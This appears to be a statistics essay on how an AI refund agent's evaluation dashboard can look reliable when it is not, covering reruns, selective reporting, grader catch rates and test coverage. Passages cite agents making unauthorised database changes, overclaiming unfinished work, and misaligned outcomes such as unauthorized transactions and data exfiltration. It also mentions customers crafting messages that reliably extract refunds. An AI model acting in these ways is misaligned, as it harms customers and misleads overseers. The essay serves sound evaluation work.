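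The computer-use study found a larger gap. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks, but all ten times on only about 36%. GPT-5 is now several generations old. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% for the newer model on OSWorld 2.0, a successor to the benchmark in the study. If that is the share of tasks completed, the share the model would complete ten times out of ten (pass^10) could be anywhere from 4% to 72.6%, depending on how difficulty varies between tasks, so the average doesn't show whether the gap has closed.

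More recent models do better on easy questions but still get some wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on repeated tries. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

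If the stricter measure requires four correct answers to each of the four variants, a family needs 16 correct answers. A model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual scores were much higher, so the errors must have been concentrated in a minority of families. A developer could find and fix those more easily than errors spread evenly across all questions.

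These figures don't show how often the models fail on ordinary easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept a question as the starting point for a family only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test also used single questions without tools, so it doesn't cover the long chains of actions in which small early differences grow. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Such errors matter little for a refund agent that reads only text, but could matter a great deal for one that accepts photographs of broken lamps.

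## Checking how each row came to be green

The calculations so far assume that the company ran the planned test once and counted every result. But the dashboard would show the same green row if the company had run the test three times and kept the best batch, or had left out the runs that went badly.

Suppose a row turns green if the agent passes at least 19 of 20 independent runs. As calculated earlier, an agent with a true reliability of 90% passes all 20 about 12.2% of the time. A single failure can occur on any of the 20 runs, so the chance of exactly 19 passes is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or 27.0%. The agent therefore has a 39.2% chance of a green row.

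If the developer may repeat a failed batch once, the row stays red only if both batches fail. The chance of green is then 1 − 0.608², or 63.0%. With two repeats, it is 1 − 0.608³, or about 77.5%.

| True reliability | One batch | Up to two batches | Up to three batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.9% | 13.4% | 19.4% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 63.0% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 98.3% | 99.97% | Over 99.99% |

A 99% reliable agent hardly ever needs a repeat, so allowing repeats mostly helps weaker agents. Pooling the batches corrects for this. An agent that passes 17 of 20 and then 19 of 20 has passed 36 of 40, or 90%. If the job history lists more than one batch for the same build, the evaluation was repeated.

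### Reruns and extra tries

Rerunning only the failed scenarios raises the score faster, because it retries every failure without risking any of the passes. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of 40 scenarios. The chance that all 40 are green is 1.5% after the first run, 67% (0.99⁴⁰) after one rerun of the failures, and 96% after a second. The sign of this practice is an uneven number of runs per scenario, with one for most and two or three for the rest.

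Many failures are intermittent, so a rerun can pass without any repair. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) ran nine models repeatedly on 20 office tasks and compared the database before and after each run to find unauthorised changes. No model made such changes on every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage during development, a single run was clean 80% of the time on average. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) ran each of five agents five times on 108 professional tasks. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks moved between pass, partial credit and fail.

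Software can also rerun tests without anyone requesting it. Khurdi found that when a run hit an error, the test program repeated it up to five times, with a new random seed each time, and kept only the last attempt. Khurdi turned this off and checked 76 places in the code that handled errors to see whether any did something similar.

If a row counts a scenario as passed when any of k tries succeeds, it measures pass@k. With five tries, a scenario that the agent gets right half the time goes green 97% of the time. This shows up in the log as far more runs than the row's denominator, such as 200 runs for a row marked 40/40.

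### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose the developer plans 60 runs and the row turns green if the pass rate is at least 95%, which allows three failures. An agent that passes 90% of the time has a 14% chance of meeting that standard. If the developer also checks after 20 and 40 runs, and stops as soon as the rate reaches 95%, the chance rises to 44%. Most of the increase comes from the check at 20 runs, because luck affects the pass rate more when there are few runs. Run totals that differ from row to row for no stated reason suggest this kind of early stopping.

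Checking results during a test does not raise the error rate if the first failure ends the attempt. A developer who stops after 200 clean runs can still report the 1.49% upper limit, because checking does not change the chance of getting 200 clean runs. The error rate rises when the developer sees a failure and then restarts the count or extends the test, as in the earlier example of going from 299 runs to 473.

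### Choosing the best of several builds

If a developer tests five builds on 20 runs each, and all five are 90% reliable, there is a 92% chance that the highest-scoring build passes at least 19 runs, assuming the builds' results are independent. The dashboard shows only that build, so the reader has to ask how many builds the developer tested.

Public leaderboards have had this problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the live site showed that even submitting the same model several times could raise the best score.

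Builds from one company tend to fail on the same questions, so each extra build increases the chance of a lucky top score less than an independent one would. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses the example of the 27 versions that Meta is known to have tested before one release. Choosing the best of those 27 requires as much extra evidence as choosing the best of 5 to 19 independent versions, depending on how similar the 27 versions' scores are. Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried, but the refund company can count its own builds.

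Choosing among prompts has the same effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for better prompts for 11 models on maths and law questions. When they scored the top prompt on the same questions they had used to choose it, the results were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of that gap is because the reference averages over several good prompts instead of taking only the best.

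### Fixing the agent and retesting on the same scenarios

Suppose customers bring 100 equally common kinds of problem and the agent always fails on ten of them. A test with one scenario for each of 40 kinds, chosen at random, will include about four of the ten. When the developer fixes those four and reruns the test, the row goes from 36/40 to 40/40. The agent still fails on the other six kinds, so its true reliability has risen only from 90% to 94%.

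This route shows up as a score that rises on the old scenarios but not on new ones. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares prompts for checking whether a text supports a claim. Two prompts tied at 16 out of 24 on the examples used for development, but differed by ten examples out of 120 on a fresh set. In a contest described in *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), entrants could see their scores on one part of the test but not on the part that decided the result. One model scored 0.856 on the visible part and 0.832 on the hidden part. The author's best entry on the hidden part scored 0.860 there but 0.844 on the visible part, so anyone choosing by visible score would have discarded it.

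Other evidence suggests that reusing a test set does little damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text models and compared choosing training settings on the test set with choosing them on separate data. Choosing them on the test set raised the average score in all 40 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.08 to 2.81 points. In 35 of the 40, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

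That is reassuring for someone choosing the best model, but less so for someone deciding whether to launch, because that decision depends on the failure rate itself. Inflation of one point would use up the refund company's 1% allowance. Fregonara and colleagues chose among 30 random settings, without using earlier results to pick the next one, and they warn that manual tuning could inflate scores more. A developer who reads each failed refund conversation and rewrites the agent's instructions is tuning manually.

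### Removing awkward scenarios

An agent that passes 36 of 40 scenarios has an upper limit of 21% on its failure rate. If the developer deletes the four failures, the record becomes 36 out of 36 and the upper limit falls to 8%. Gaps in the scenario numbers, or a denominator that shrinks from one build to the next, would reveal the deletion.

Some scenarios should be deleted. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, are broken. But the developer needs a reason for deleting a scenario that doesn't depend on the agent having failed it. *AOS-Bench* (2026) dropped ten tasks because the grader's output contained no test results, and another because its grader needed a password that the test environment didn't provide. The developer should check the scenarios that the agent passed in the same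 way, since a broken scenario can also produce a false pass.

### Excluding runs as infrastructure errors

If the simulated order database doesn't start, the agent can't look up the lamp, and counting the run as a failure would be unfair. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) describes a similar case. The agent's vision service went offline, the agent correctly reported that it couldn't see, and the grader marked a failure. The team now excludes every run with a connection error to that service. They wrote this rule after seeing the failures, but it removes passes as well.

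The category can also hide many real failures. In an analysis of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filtered out about 27% of the original runs as infrastructure errors. If the refund agent's developer excluded just three real failures, counting them alongside the 200 passes would give an observed failure rate of 1.5%, above the gate.

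Excluded runs are seldom a random sample. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5% when the company lifted strict limits on computing resources. Most of the tasks that crashed under the strict limits would have failed anyway, so excluding them would have removed mostly failures. People also look for faults more readily when a score is bad, so a fault that raises a score may go unnoticed. *Mizan* (2026), a test of Iraqi Arabic, publicly retracted and repeated two results after near-zero scores on one part suggested an infrastructure failure.

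Benchmarks differ in which runs they repeat and which they count as failures. *HippoCamp* (2026) reruns timeouts and empty answers, while *TerminalWorld* (2026) counts a timeout as a failure. A customer who gets an empty answer has not received a refund, so the refund company should count it as a failure.

Before testing, the company can adopt a rule based on the one in *InfraBench* (2026). If the setup fails before the agent receives the customer's message, the developer repeats the run and keeps both records. Once the agent has received the message, the run counts, even if it crashes or times out. *InfraBench* also counts runs in which the agent damages its own test environment, so that an agent can't get a retry by breaking something. The company could add one exception for outages that a separate service log confirms and the agent could not have caused, provided that software applies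 it to passes and failures alike before anyone sees the grades.

The dashboard should also show how the result would change if every excluded run had failed. In Khurdi's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 caused no damage in 16 runs of one task, but five of the 16 ended in errors, so Khurdi reports an upper figure of five out of 16 beside the zero. The dashboard should treat missing scenarios the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. A score of 70% on 477 problems could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

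### Reading many rows at once

The more rows a dashboard has, the more likely it is that some are green by luck. If the agent's true reliability is 90% on each of 30 rows, about four rows will still show 20 out of 20. It would be a mistake to call those four the agent's strengths, because it is no more reliable on them than on the others.

Even a good agent will often have a red row by chance. If an agent is 99% reliable on each of 30 rows, and a row needs 19 passes out of 20 to be green, each row is green 98.3% of the time, but the whole page is green only 60% of the time. A company that insists on an all-green page will therefore often have a harmless reason to rerun a row, but routinely rerunning red rows will also let weak ones through.

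If the page's 30 rows are independent and each has its own 95% interval, all 30 intervals contain their true values only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). *Simultaneous intervals* are wide enough that all of them contain their true values 95% of the time. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% error rate by the number of rows and works whether or not the rows are independent. It raises the upper limit on a row's failure rate after 20 clean runs from 14% to 27%, and ruling out a 1% failure rate on every row takes 637 clean runs per row instead of 299. The Šidák correction, which assumes independent rows, requires only two fewer runs per row.

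A gate that requires every row to pass its own 95% test needs no correction for multiple tests. If any row's true failure rate is too high, that row has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the gate has at most a 5% chance of wrongly allowing a launch. Claims about individual rows, such as "the agent is safe on cancellations", do need the correction, especially if somebody chose the row after seeing the results.

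The weakest rows need the most extra runs. A row with 17 passes out of 20 has a 95% Wilson interval from 64% to 95%, so its fault could be serious or minor. Pass rates vary more by chance when they are further from 100%, so measuring an 85% reliable row takes about 6.5 times as many runs as measuring a 98% reliable one to the same precision. The developer should report the new runs separately, because the lowest scores are partly bad luck and will tend to rise on retesting, while the highest scores are partly good luck and will stay too high if nobody retests those rows.

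### Remedies and their costs

A written analysis plan is the easiest remedy. It fixes the scenarios, the number of runs, the stopping rule, the exclusions and the number of builds before testing starts. Khurdi wrote such a plan before running the models reserved for the final test, and any later repair to the test software would have disqualified a model that had already run. Following the plan, Khurdi downgraded a finding that had looked promising. Plans reduce flexibility, and unforeseen faults will sometimes force a change, which the developer should record with its date and reason.

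Logging every attempt also takes little effort, since software can do it. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) reports 768 scored runs from eight agents and 414 unscored runs, with the unscored ones grouped by reason. Most of the unscored runs ended in service failures or cancellations, but 65 were valid runs left out because only the three most recent counted for each agent and task. The choice of runs never depended on their scores.

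Held-out scenarios, which nobody uses during development, cost more. At the earlier prices, a set large enough for the 1% gate costs $6,279, and the company can use it for only one launch decision. If the agent fails and the developer studies the failures, the next build needs a new set. Testing several builds on the same set requires a stricter standard, so with five builds, each needs 459 clean runs instead of 299 to keep the total error at 5%.

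#### Sequential methods

*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the developer chooses the number of runs in advance. A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each run, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The developer can therefore check the results after every run and stop at any time.

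The idea behind it works like a bet against the agent's being too unreliable. The company starts with 1 point and tests a new scenario each time. After a pass it multiplies its points by 0.998/0.99, a gain of 0.8%, and after a failure by 0.002/0.01, a loss of 80%. Each multiplier is the likelihood ratio of that result for a failure rate of 0.2% against one of 1%. If the true failure rate is 1%, the points stay level on average:

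0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × (0.002/0.01) = 1

If the failure rate is higher, the points shrink on average. The chance of ever reaching 20 points is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality, so the company can launch as soon as it reaches 20.

| Failures so far | Runs needed, fixed plan | Runs needed, betting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

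The betting rule needs about a quarter more runs, but the company doesn't have to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. It does have to choose the 0.2% beforehand, and an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would make almost no progress on average. A confidence sequence comes from making similar bets against every possible failure rate and keeping the rates those bets have not ruled out. After 200 runs without a failure, a version that spreads its bets evenly gives an upper limit of 4.1% on the failure rate, compared with 1.49% for the ordinary method.

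*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence sequences to decide which edits a self-improving program should keep. In six recorded sequences of edits, the method needed an average of 19.4% of the available test scores and reached no wrong verdicts. It can also divide one error allowance among all the rounds of editing. Its guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks in the test, so a program could improve on those tasks without improving on new ones.

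### Regression suites

Developers may object that they are supposed to reuse tests. A *regression suite* is a set of scenarios, many from past failures, that a developer runs after every change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the full suite before releasing any change to a prompt, because fixing one problem can bring back another.

The objection is right that these suites detect the return of known faults, and a failure is as informative on the hundredth use as on the first. But a clean result doesn't estimate the failure rate on new tasks, because the developer has already changed the agent until it passed these scenarios. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* therefore also recommends separate held-out sets. A used held-out set can join the regression suite, so the company gets some further value from its $6,279.

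Even for known faults, one pass may not be enough to show that the fault is gone. If the lamp fault used to appear on 20% of runs, an agent that still has it will pass a single run 80% of the time and five in a row 33% of the time. It takes 14 runs of that scenario to bring the chance of such an agent passing every one below 5%.

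## Checking that the grader catches failures

The grader decided every pass counted so far, so the refund agent's 200 passes could mean that it made no mistakes or that the grader missed the ones it made. More runs with the same grader don't help rule out the second possibility. The earlier grader, for example, checked only the amount of each refund, so it would miss other kinds of mistakes no matter how many runs it graded.

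Two rates describe how often a grader is wrong. The *catch rate*, s, is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. The *false alarm rate*, f, is the share of true passes that it marks as failures. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the failure rate on the dashboard will on average be

observed failure rate = s · p + f · (1 − p)

If a grader catches 80% of failures and wrongly marks 1% of passes as failures, an agent that fails on 3% of tasks has an observed failure rate of about 3.4%, of which 2.4 points are real failures and the rest are false alarms. If the agent fails on 1% of tasks, the observed rate is about 1.8%, and more than half of the runs marked as failures are passes.

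### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for p gives

p = (observed failure rate − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and researchers now use it for AI graders too. In the first example, it turns the observed 3.4% back into 3%.

The correction is unreliable when failures are rare, because a small error in estimating the false alarm rate can be as large as the failure rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In a separate study of the same rapid test, one of 32 uninfected women had tested positive. That one false alarm is the main reason the corrected estimate drops to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points, which is larger than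 the estimate.

The corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is lower than the assumed false alarm rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one of the grader's two error rates on a film catalogue from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

In the extreme case, the grader reports no failures. If its false alarm rate is 1% and its catch rate is 80%, the corrected failure rate is −1.3%. If it raises no false alarms, the corrected rate is exactly zero, whether it catches 80% of failures or 8%, because the correction then only rescales the number of reported failures, which is zero.

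### The upper limit with an imperfect grader

The upper limit still works, because it depends on how likely a clean record is. Without false alarms, the chance that the grader marks a run as a failure is s · p, so the limit is the value of p that satisfies

(1 − s · p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 200 runs, treated as independent, the upper limit on s · p is 1.49%, so the upper limit on p is 1.49% divided by the catch rate. At a catch rate of 80%, the limit on p is 1.86%, or 186 failed tasks a day. Leaving out false alarms is cautious because including them would make a clean record less likely and lower the limit.

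| Catch rate | Upper limit after 200 clean runs | Clean runs needed for the 1% gate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.49% | 299 |
| 80% | 1.86% | 373 |
| 60% | 2.5% | 498 |
| 20% | 7.4% | 1,497 |

Vets have the same problem when they try to show that a region's cattle are free of a disease and no animal has tested positive. They also usually assume that there are no false alarms. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches…*, explain that this is because somebody investigates every positive result until it is confirmed or ruled out. AI developers tend to investigate red runs the same way. Investigating only the red runs removes false alarms, but it never finds a failure that the grader marked as a pass.

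The catch rate is also an estimate. If the company tested the grader on 20 known failures and it caught 16, the observed catch rate is 80%, but its one-sided 95% lower limit is about 60%. Dividing 1.49% by 60% gives an upper limit of about 2.5% on the agent's failure rate.

That 2.5% combines two limits, each with up to a 5% chance of being wrong. It can be wrong only if at least one limit is wrong, which has at most a 10% chance of happening, so the company is guaranteed only 90% confidence. The actual confidence is usually higher, because when one limit is slightly wrong, the other is often loose enough to compensate. A company that wants a guaranteed 95% can compute each limit at 97.5% confidence, which raises the result to 3.2%.

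### A gate that never turned red

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real agent, much like the refund agent, that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model grades the agent's conversations. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated launch gate reported no failures. A person who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects, such as problems with the cart's contents or with confirming an order.

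The grading model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of those notes, 114 concerned the cart or the confirmation step, but the grading form had only three headings (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. The gate didn't use the scores from this form. It turned red only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke one of a few fixed rules, so a better grading model would not have changed the result.

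These figures come from one company's agent, and by design the test included many of the long, complicated conversations that the gate handled worst. When two people independently read 80 conversations, one marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, with eight in common. Human readers can also miss defects, so the first batch probably contained more than 23.

### Why agreement with people is not enough

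Developers often justify a model grader by reporting how often it agrees with people. When failures are rare, this figure can be almost meaningless. If an agent fails on 1% of tasks, a grader that passes everything agrees with a perfect human grader 99% of the time but catches none of the failures.

High agreement can also hide a bias in favour of one group of results. Arawjo shows this with 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Six language models scored each essay, and he averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the averages agreed with trained human raters at a kappa of 0.66. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and researchers conventionally call 0.66 "substantial".) A standard test on the model scores found a difference in quality between topics (p = 0.00019). The human scores for all 860 essays showed no significant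 difference (p = 0.47).

The models had overrated essays on one topic by about 0.15 points on a five-point scale and slightly underrated those on another. A bias that small hardly affects agreement, but across hundreds of essays it is enough to produce a convincing false finding. In Arawjo's simulations of pass-or-fail grading, false findings occurred about 37% of the time even with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 5% for a sound test. The refund company could make the same mistake when comparing two builds if one build writes longer replies and the grader scores longer replies too highly.

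Arawjo's remedy is *prediction-powered inference*, which uses a small human-labelled sample to estimate the grader's bias and subtract it. For a failure rate, the basic version is

corrected rate = grader's rate on all runs + (human rate − grader's rate) on the labelled runs

Suppose the grader marks 2% of 1,000 runs as failures. People then check a random 100 of the 1,000 and find four failures where the grader found three. That is one more failure per 100 runs, so the corrected rate is 2% + 1% = 3%. The method also widens the confidence interval because the labelled sample is small. On the essays, the corrected test found no significant difference (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of labelled essays, the corrected test gave a false finding in 5% of them.

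Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, chosen at random and never used to tune the grader. Thirty is far too few when the labels show no disagreements with the grader. If people read 30 of the refund agent's runs and agree with every pass, the method treats the grader as perfect and makes no correction, although 30 clean readings alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Arawjo acknowledges this gap and suggests adding two imaginary disagreements to the labelled sample, one in each direction.

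### Asking the same grader again

A model grader can also give different verdicts on the same material. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) had two OpenAI models choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from that question's majority verdict, and on 28% of the questions, more than 20% of the verdicts differed. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the average to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

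Pass-or-fail grading may well be steadier. Yagubyan used older models, deliberately chose answers of similar quality, and shuffled their order between trials, which may explain some of the flips. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished. It judged each of 774 runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs.

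But a grader can give the same wrong verdict every time, and then a majority vote doesn't help. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open-weight models each judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference solution. On the set in which half the answers were right, the correlation between a model's verdicts on the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. By the design effect formula used earlier for repeated runs, ten verdicts carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, but the correlation wasn't clearly related to size.

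The refund company might grade every run twice and count it as a failure if either verdict is a fail. This would raise a catch rate of 80% to 96% if the two verdicts were independent, but only to 88% if their correlation were 0.5, and to 81% if it were 0.93. A grader that doesn't check the recipient's name, for example, will miss a refund to the wrong customer both times. Grading twice would also increase false alarms.

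Repeated verdicts can't replace human labels either. Zhang and Martinez tested a standard statistical model that estimates a grader's error rates from its repeated verdicts alone, assuming those verdicts are independent. The model underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings.

### Planting failures and reading passes

To measure the catch rate, the company needs runs that it knows are failures. A random sample contains very few of them. If the agent fails on 1% of tasks, people would have to read about 5,000 runs to find 50 failures. Planting failures takes much less work. The developer takes finished runs and changes the outcome, for example so that the refund goes to the wrong customer, or the agent promises a refund and never issues it. The developer then mixes the altered runs with ordinary ones and sends them through the whole system, up to the dashboard, because testing the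 grader alone would miss a fault like the coffee company's, which lies between the grader and the gate.

Here is what different numbers of planted failures would show if the grader caught 80% of them each time:

| Planted failures | Caught | Lower limit on catch rate | Upper limit on the agent's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 16 | 60% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 40 | 68% | 2.2% |
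| 100 | 80 | 72% | 2.1% |

About 50 planted failures is a sensible target, because adding another 50 would lower the limit by only about 0.1 percentage points. Even with unlimited planted failures, the limit would not fall below 1.86%.

Planting failures makes them far more common in the labelled set than in real use. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this biases prediction-powered inference but not the Rogan-Gladen correction, as long as the grader treats a failure the same way in both sets. The upper limit above relies on the same condition, which is easy to violate. Invented failures may be more obvious than real ones. Failures from earlier builds are more realistic, but somebody has already noticed them, so they may also be easier to catch than average.

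The catch rate also depends on the mix of failures. If the developer plants ten failures of each of five kinds, and the grader catches all of them except the ten refunds to the wrong customer, the overall catch rate is 80%. If half of the agent's real failures are of that kind, the true catch rate is 50%, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3.0%. The company should look at the catch rate for each kind, and treat any kind that the grader always misses as untested.

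People should also read every run marked as a failure and a random sample of passes, without seeing the grader's verdicts. Reading 50 passes and finding nothing wrong only shows that the failure rate among passes is below about 5.8%, so this can't replace the planted failures. It mainly helps find kinds of failure nobody thought to plant. With only 200 runs, the company could have people read all of them, preferably with two readers per run, because the coffee company's readers often missed what the other had found.

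The dashboard can then show the catch rate beside the pass count, as in "200/200 passed; grader caught 40 of 50 planted failures". If the developer improves the grader after seeing which ten it missed, they need a new set of planted failures to measure the new catch rate. If the grader caught all 50 in the new set, the upper limit on the agent's failure rate would fall from 2.2% to 1.6%, still above the 1% gate.

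## Judging what the test says about real use

Even with a perfect grader, the limits calculated so far apply only to the population the 40 scenarios came from, and customers may bring kinds of tasks that the test doesn't include.

Suppose a share w of real tasks is of a kind missing from the test. Then

overall failure rate = (1 − w) · p + w · q

where p is the failure rate on the kinds in the test and q is the rate on the missing kind. The upper limit on p is 1.49% at best, because that figure treats all 200 runs as independent. The test provides no information about q, which could be as high as 100%. If w is 5%, the overall failure rate could be as high as

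0.95 × 1.49% + 0.05 × 100% = 1.42% + 5% = 6.4%

or about 640 failed tasks a day. More runs on the same kinds of task hardly help. After 20,000 clean runs the first term would be close to zero, but the total could still be 5%.

The company can reduce this uncertainty by writing scenarios for the missing kind or by showing that w is small. If human staff have been handling refunds, someone could read a random sample of 299 past requests. If all of them belong to kinds in the test, the upper limit on w is 1%, by the same formula as for clean runs. The result depends on how broadly the person reading the requests defines a kind. A refund request for a lamp that arrived broken in one of three parcels might count as a broken item or as a split order, and the agent may handle only one of those well.

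The proportions also matter when the test includes every kind of task. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of split orders and 0.5% of everything else. If split orders make up 10% of the test, the average failure rate is 0.95%, which is within the gate. If they make up 30% of real tasks, the failure rate in real use is 1.85%. The developer can correct for this by measuring the failure rate for each kind of task separately and weighting it by that kind's share of real tasks.

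### Weak groups behind an average

An agent can meet the 1% gate overall and still fail often for one group of customers. Suppose split orders are 5% of real tasks and the agent fails on 15% of them. Those failures add 0.75 percentage points to the overall failure rate, so the agent still meets the gate if it fails on no more than about 0.26% of other tasks.

The refund agent's clean record is weak evidence against this. If two of the 40 scenarios involve split orders, the agent has passed ten runs on them. The upper limit on its failure rate for split orders is 26% if those runs are independent, and 78% if runs of the same scenario always end the same way.

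An average can hide large differences between categories, as the simulated office tasks in the system card for GPT-6 Astra show. Without the written approval policy, OpenAI reports an overall misaligned outcome rate of 3.4%, but the rate was 6.8% for unauthorized transactions and 0.0% in four of the seven categories. With the policy, the overall rate fell to 3.0%, while the rate of data exfiltration (sending private data where it shouldn't go) rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, an increase small enough to be chance. A company whose agent pays out money should look at the rate for unauthorized transactions before the average.

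### Ten steps at 99%

Some dashboards have a row for each step of a task, such as identifying the customer, finding the order and calculating the refund. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.99¹⁰ = 90.4%

At 10,000 tasks a day, that is about 960 failures, although every row shows 99%.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently. The whole process would succeed 99% of the time if every step failed on the same tasks, and 90% of the time if no two steps failed on the same task. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for these rates.

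Each step's success rate may be different in the full process. An agent that opens the wrong order may notice that the address doesn't match and correct its mistake. But developers often test each step with tidy inputs, while in real use a step has to work with whatever the previous one produced. A summary of the complaint might pass its own test and still omit a detail that the refund calculation needs.

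For a process with ten independent steps to succeed 99% of the time, each step must be about 99.9% reliable. Ruling out a 0.1% failure rate takes 2,995 clean runs per step, or nearly 30,000 in total, while testing the complete process against the 1% gate takes 299. Rows for individual steps are more useful for finding where a failed task went wrong.

### Safety benchmarks and real queries

Kaur compared prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The comparison measured similarity both by shared words and by a neural network's representation of meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055.

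Part of this gap is unavoidable, since prompts about one subject will always resemble each other more than they resemble a varied collection. The result still shows that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic, so a rate measured on them can't be read as a rate per ordinary conversation.

The comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Their designers wanted hostile prompts, which could differ greatly from ordinary use and still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question, and thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

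Kaur also argues that a clean test record places no limit on the rate of harm in real use unless something links the test tasks to the real ones. All the harmful cases could be of a kind that users often bring but the test almost never includes. The 5% example is a mild version of this, because it assumes that 95% of real tasks resemble the test.

The refund agent's attackers are customers who want money the company doesn't owe them. Their share of the traffic may also change after launch. If one finds a message that reliably produces a refund and posts it online, a kind of task that was very rare in the company's old records could become common within a day.

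### From a failure rate to daily incidents

The expected number of failures is the number of tasks multiplied by the failure rate, so a 1.49% rate means 149 expected failures in 10,000 tasks. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses this formula to estimate incidents from test results, and describes it as a first approximation that assumes independent runs.

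If failures are correlated, the average is still correct, but the number of failures can vary more from day to day. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day with a 1.49% failure rate would have between about 125 and 173 failures on most days if the failures were independent. The same average could come from an agent that works perfectly for 66 days and then fails on every task on the 67th, perhaps because the format of order numbers changed. A company with enough staff to correct 149 mistakes a day could cope with the first agent, but not with 10,000 mistakes in one day.

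Broadwater ran four models on 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH, most of them requests for something harmful. At temperature 0, each model answered every prompt 100 times. The table shows the expected incidents per 100,000 queries for two small open-weight models under three definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
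| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gemma has 2.5 to 11.4 times as many incidents as GPT-OSS-20B, depending on how an incident is defined. Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, which is a nuisance but seldom dangerous. The figures apply only to queries like the 90 test prompts. A service where one query in a thousand is like them would have far fewer incidents.

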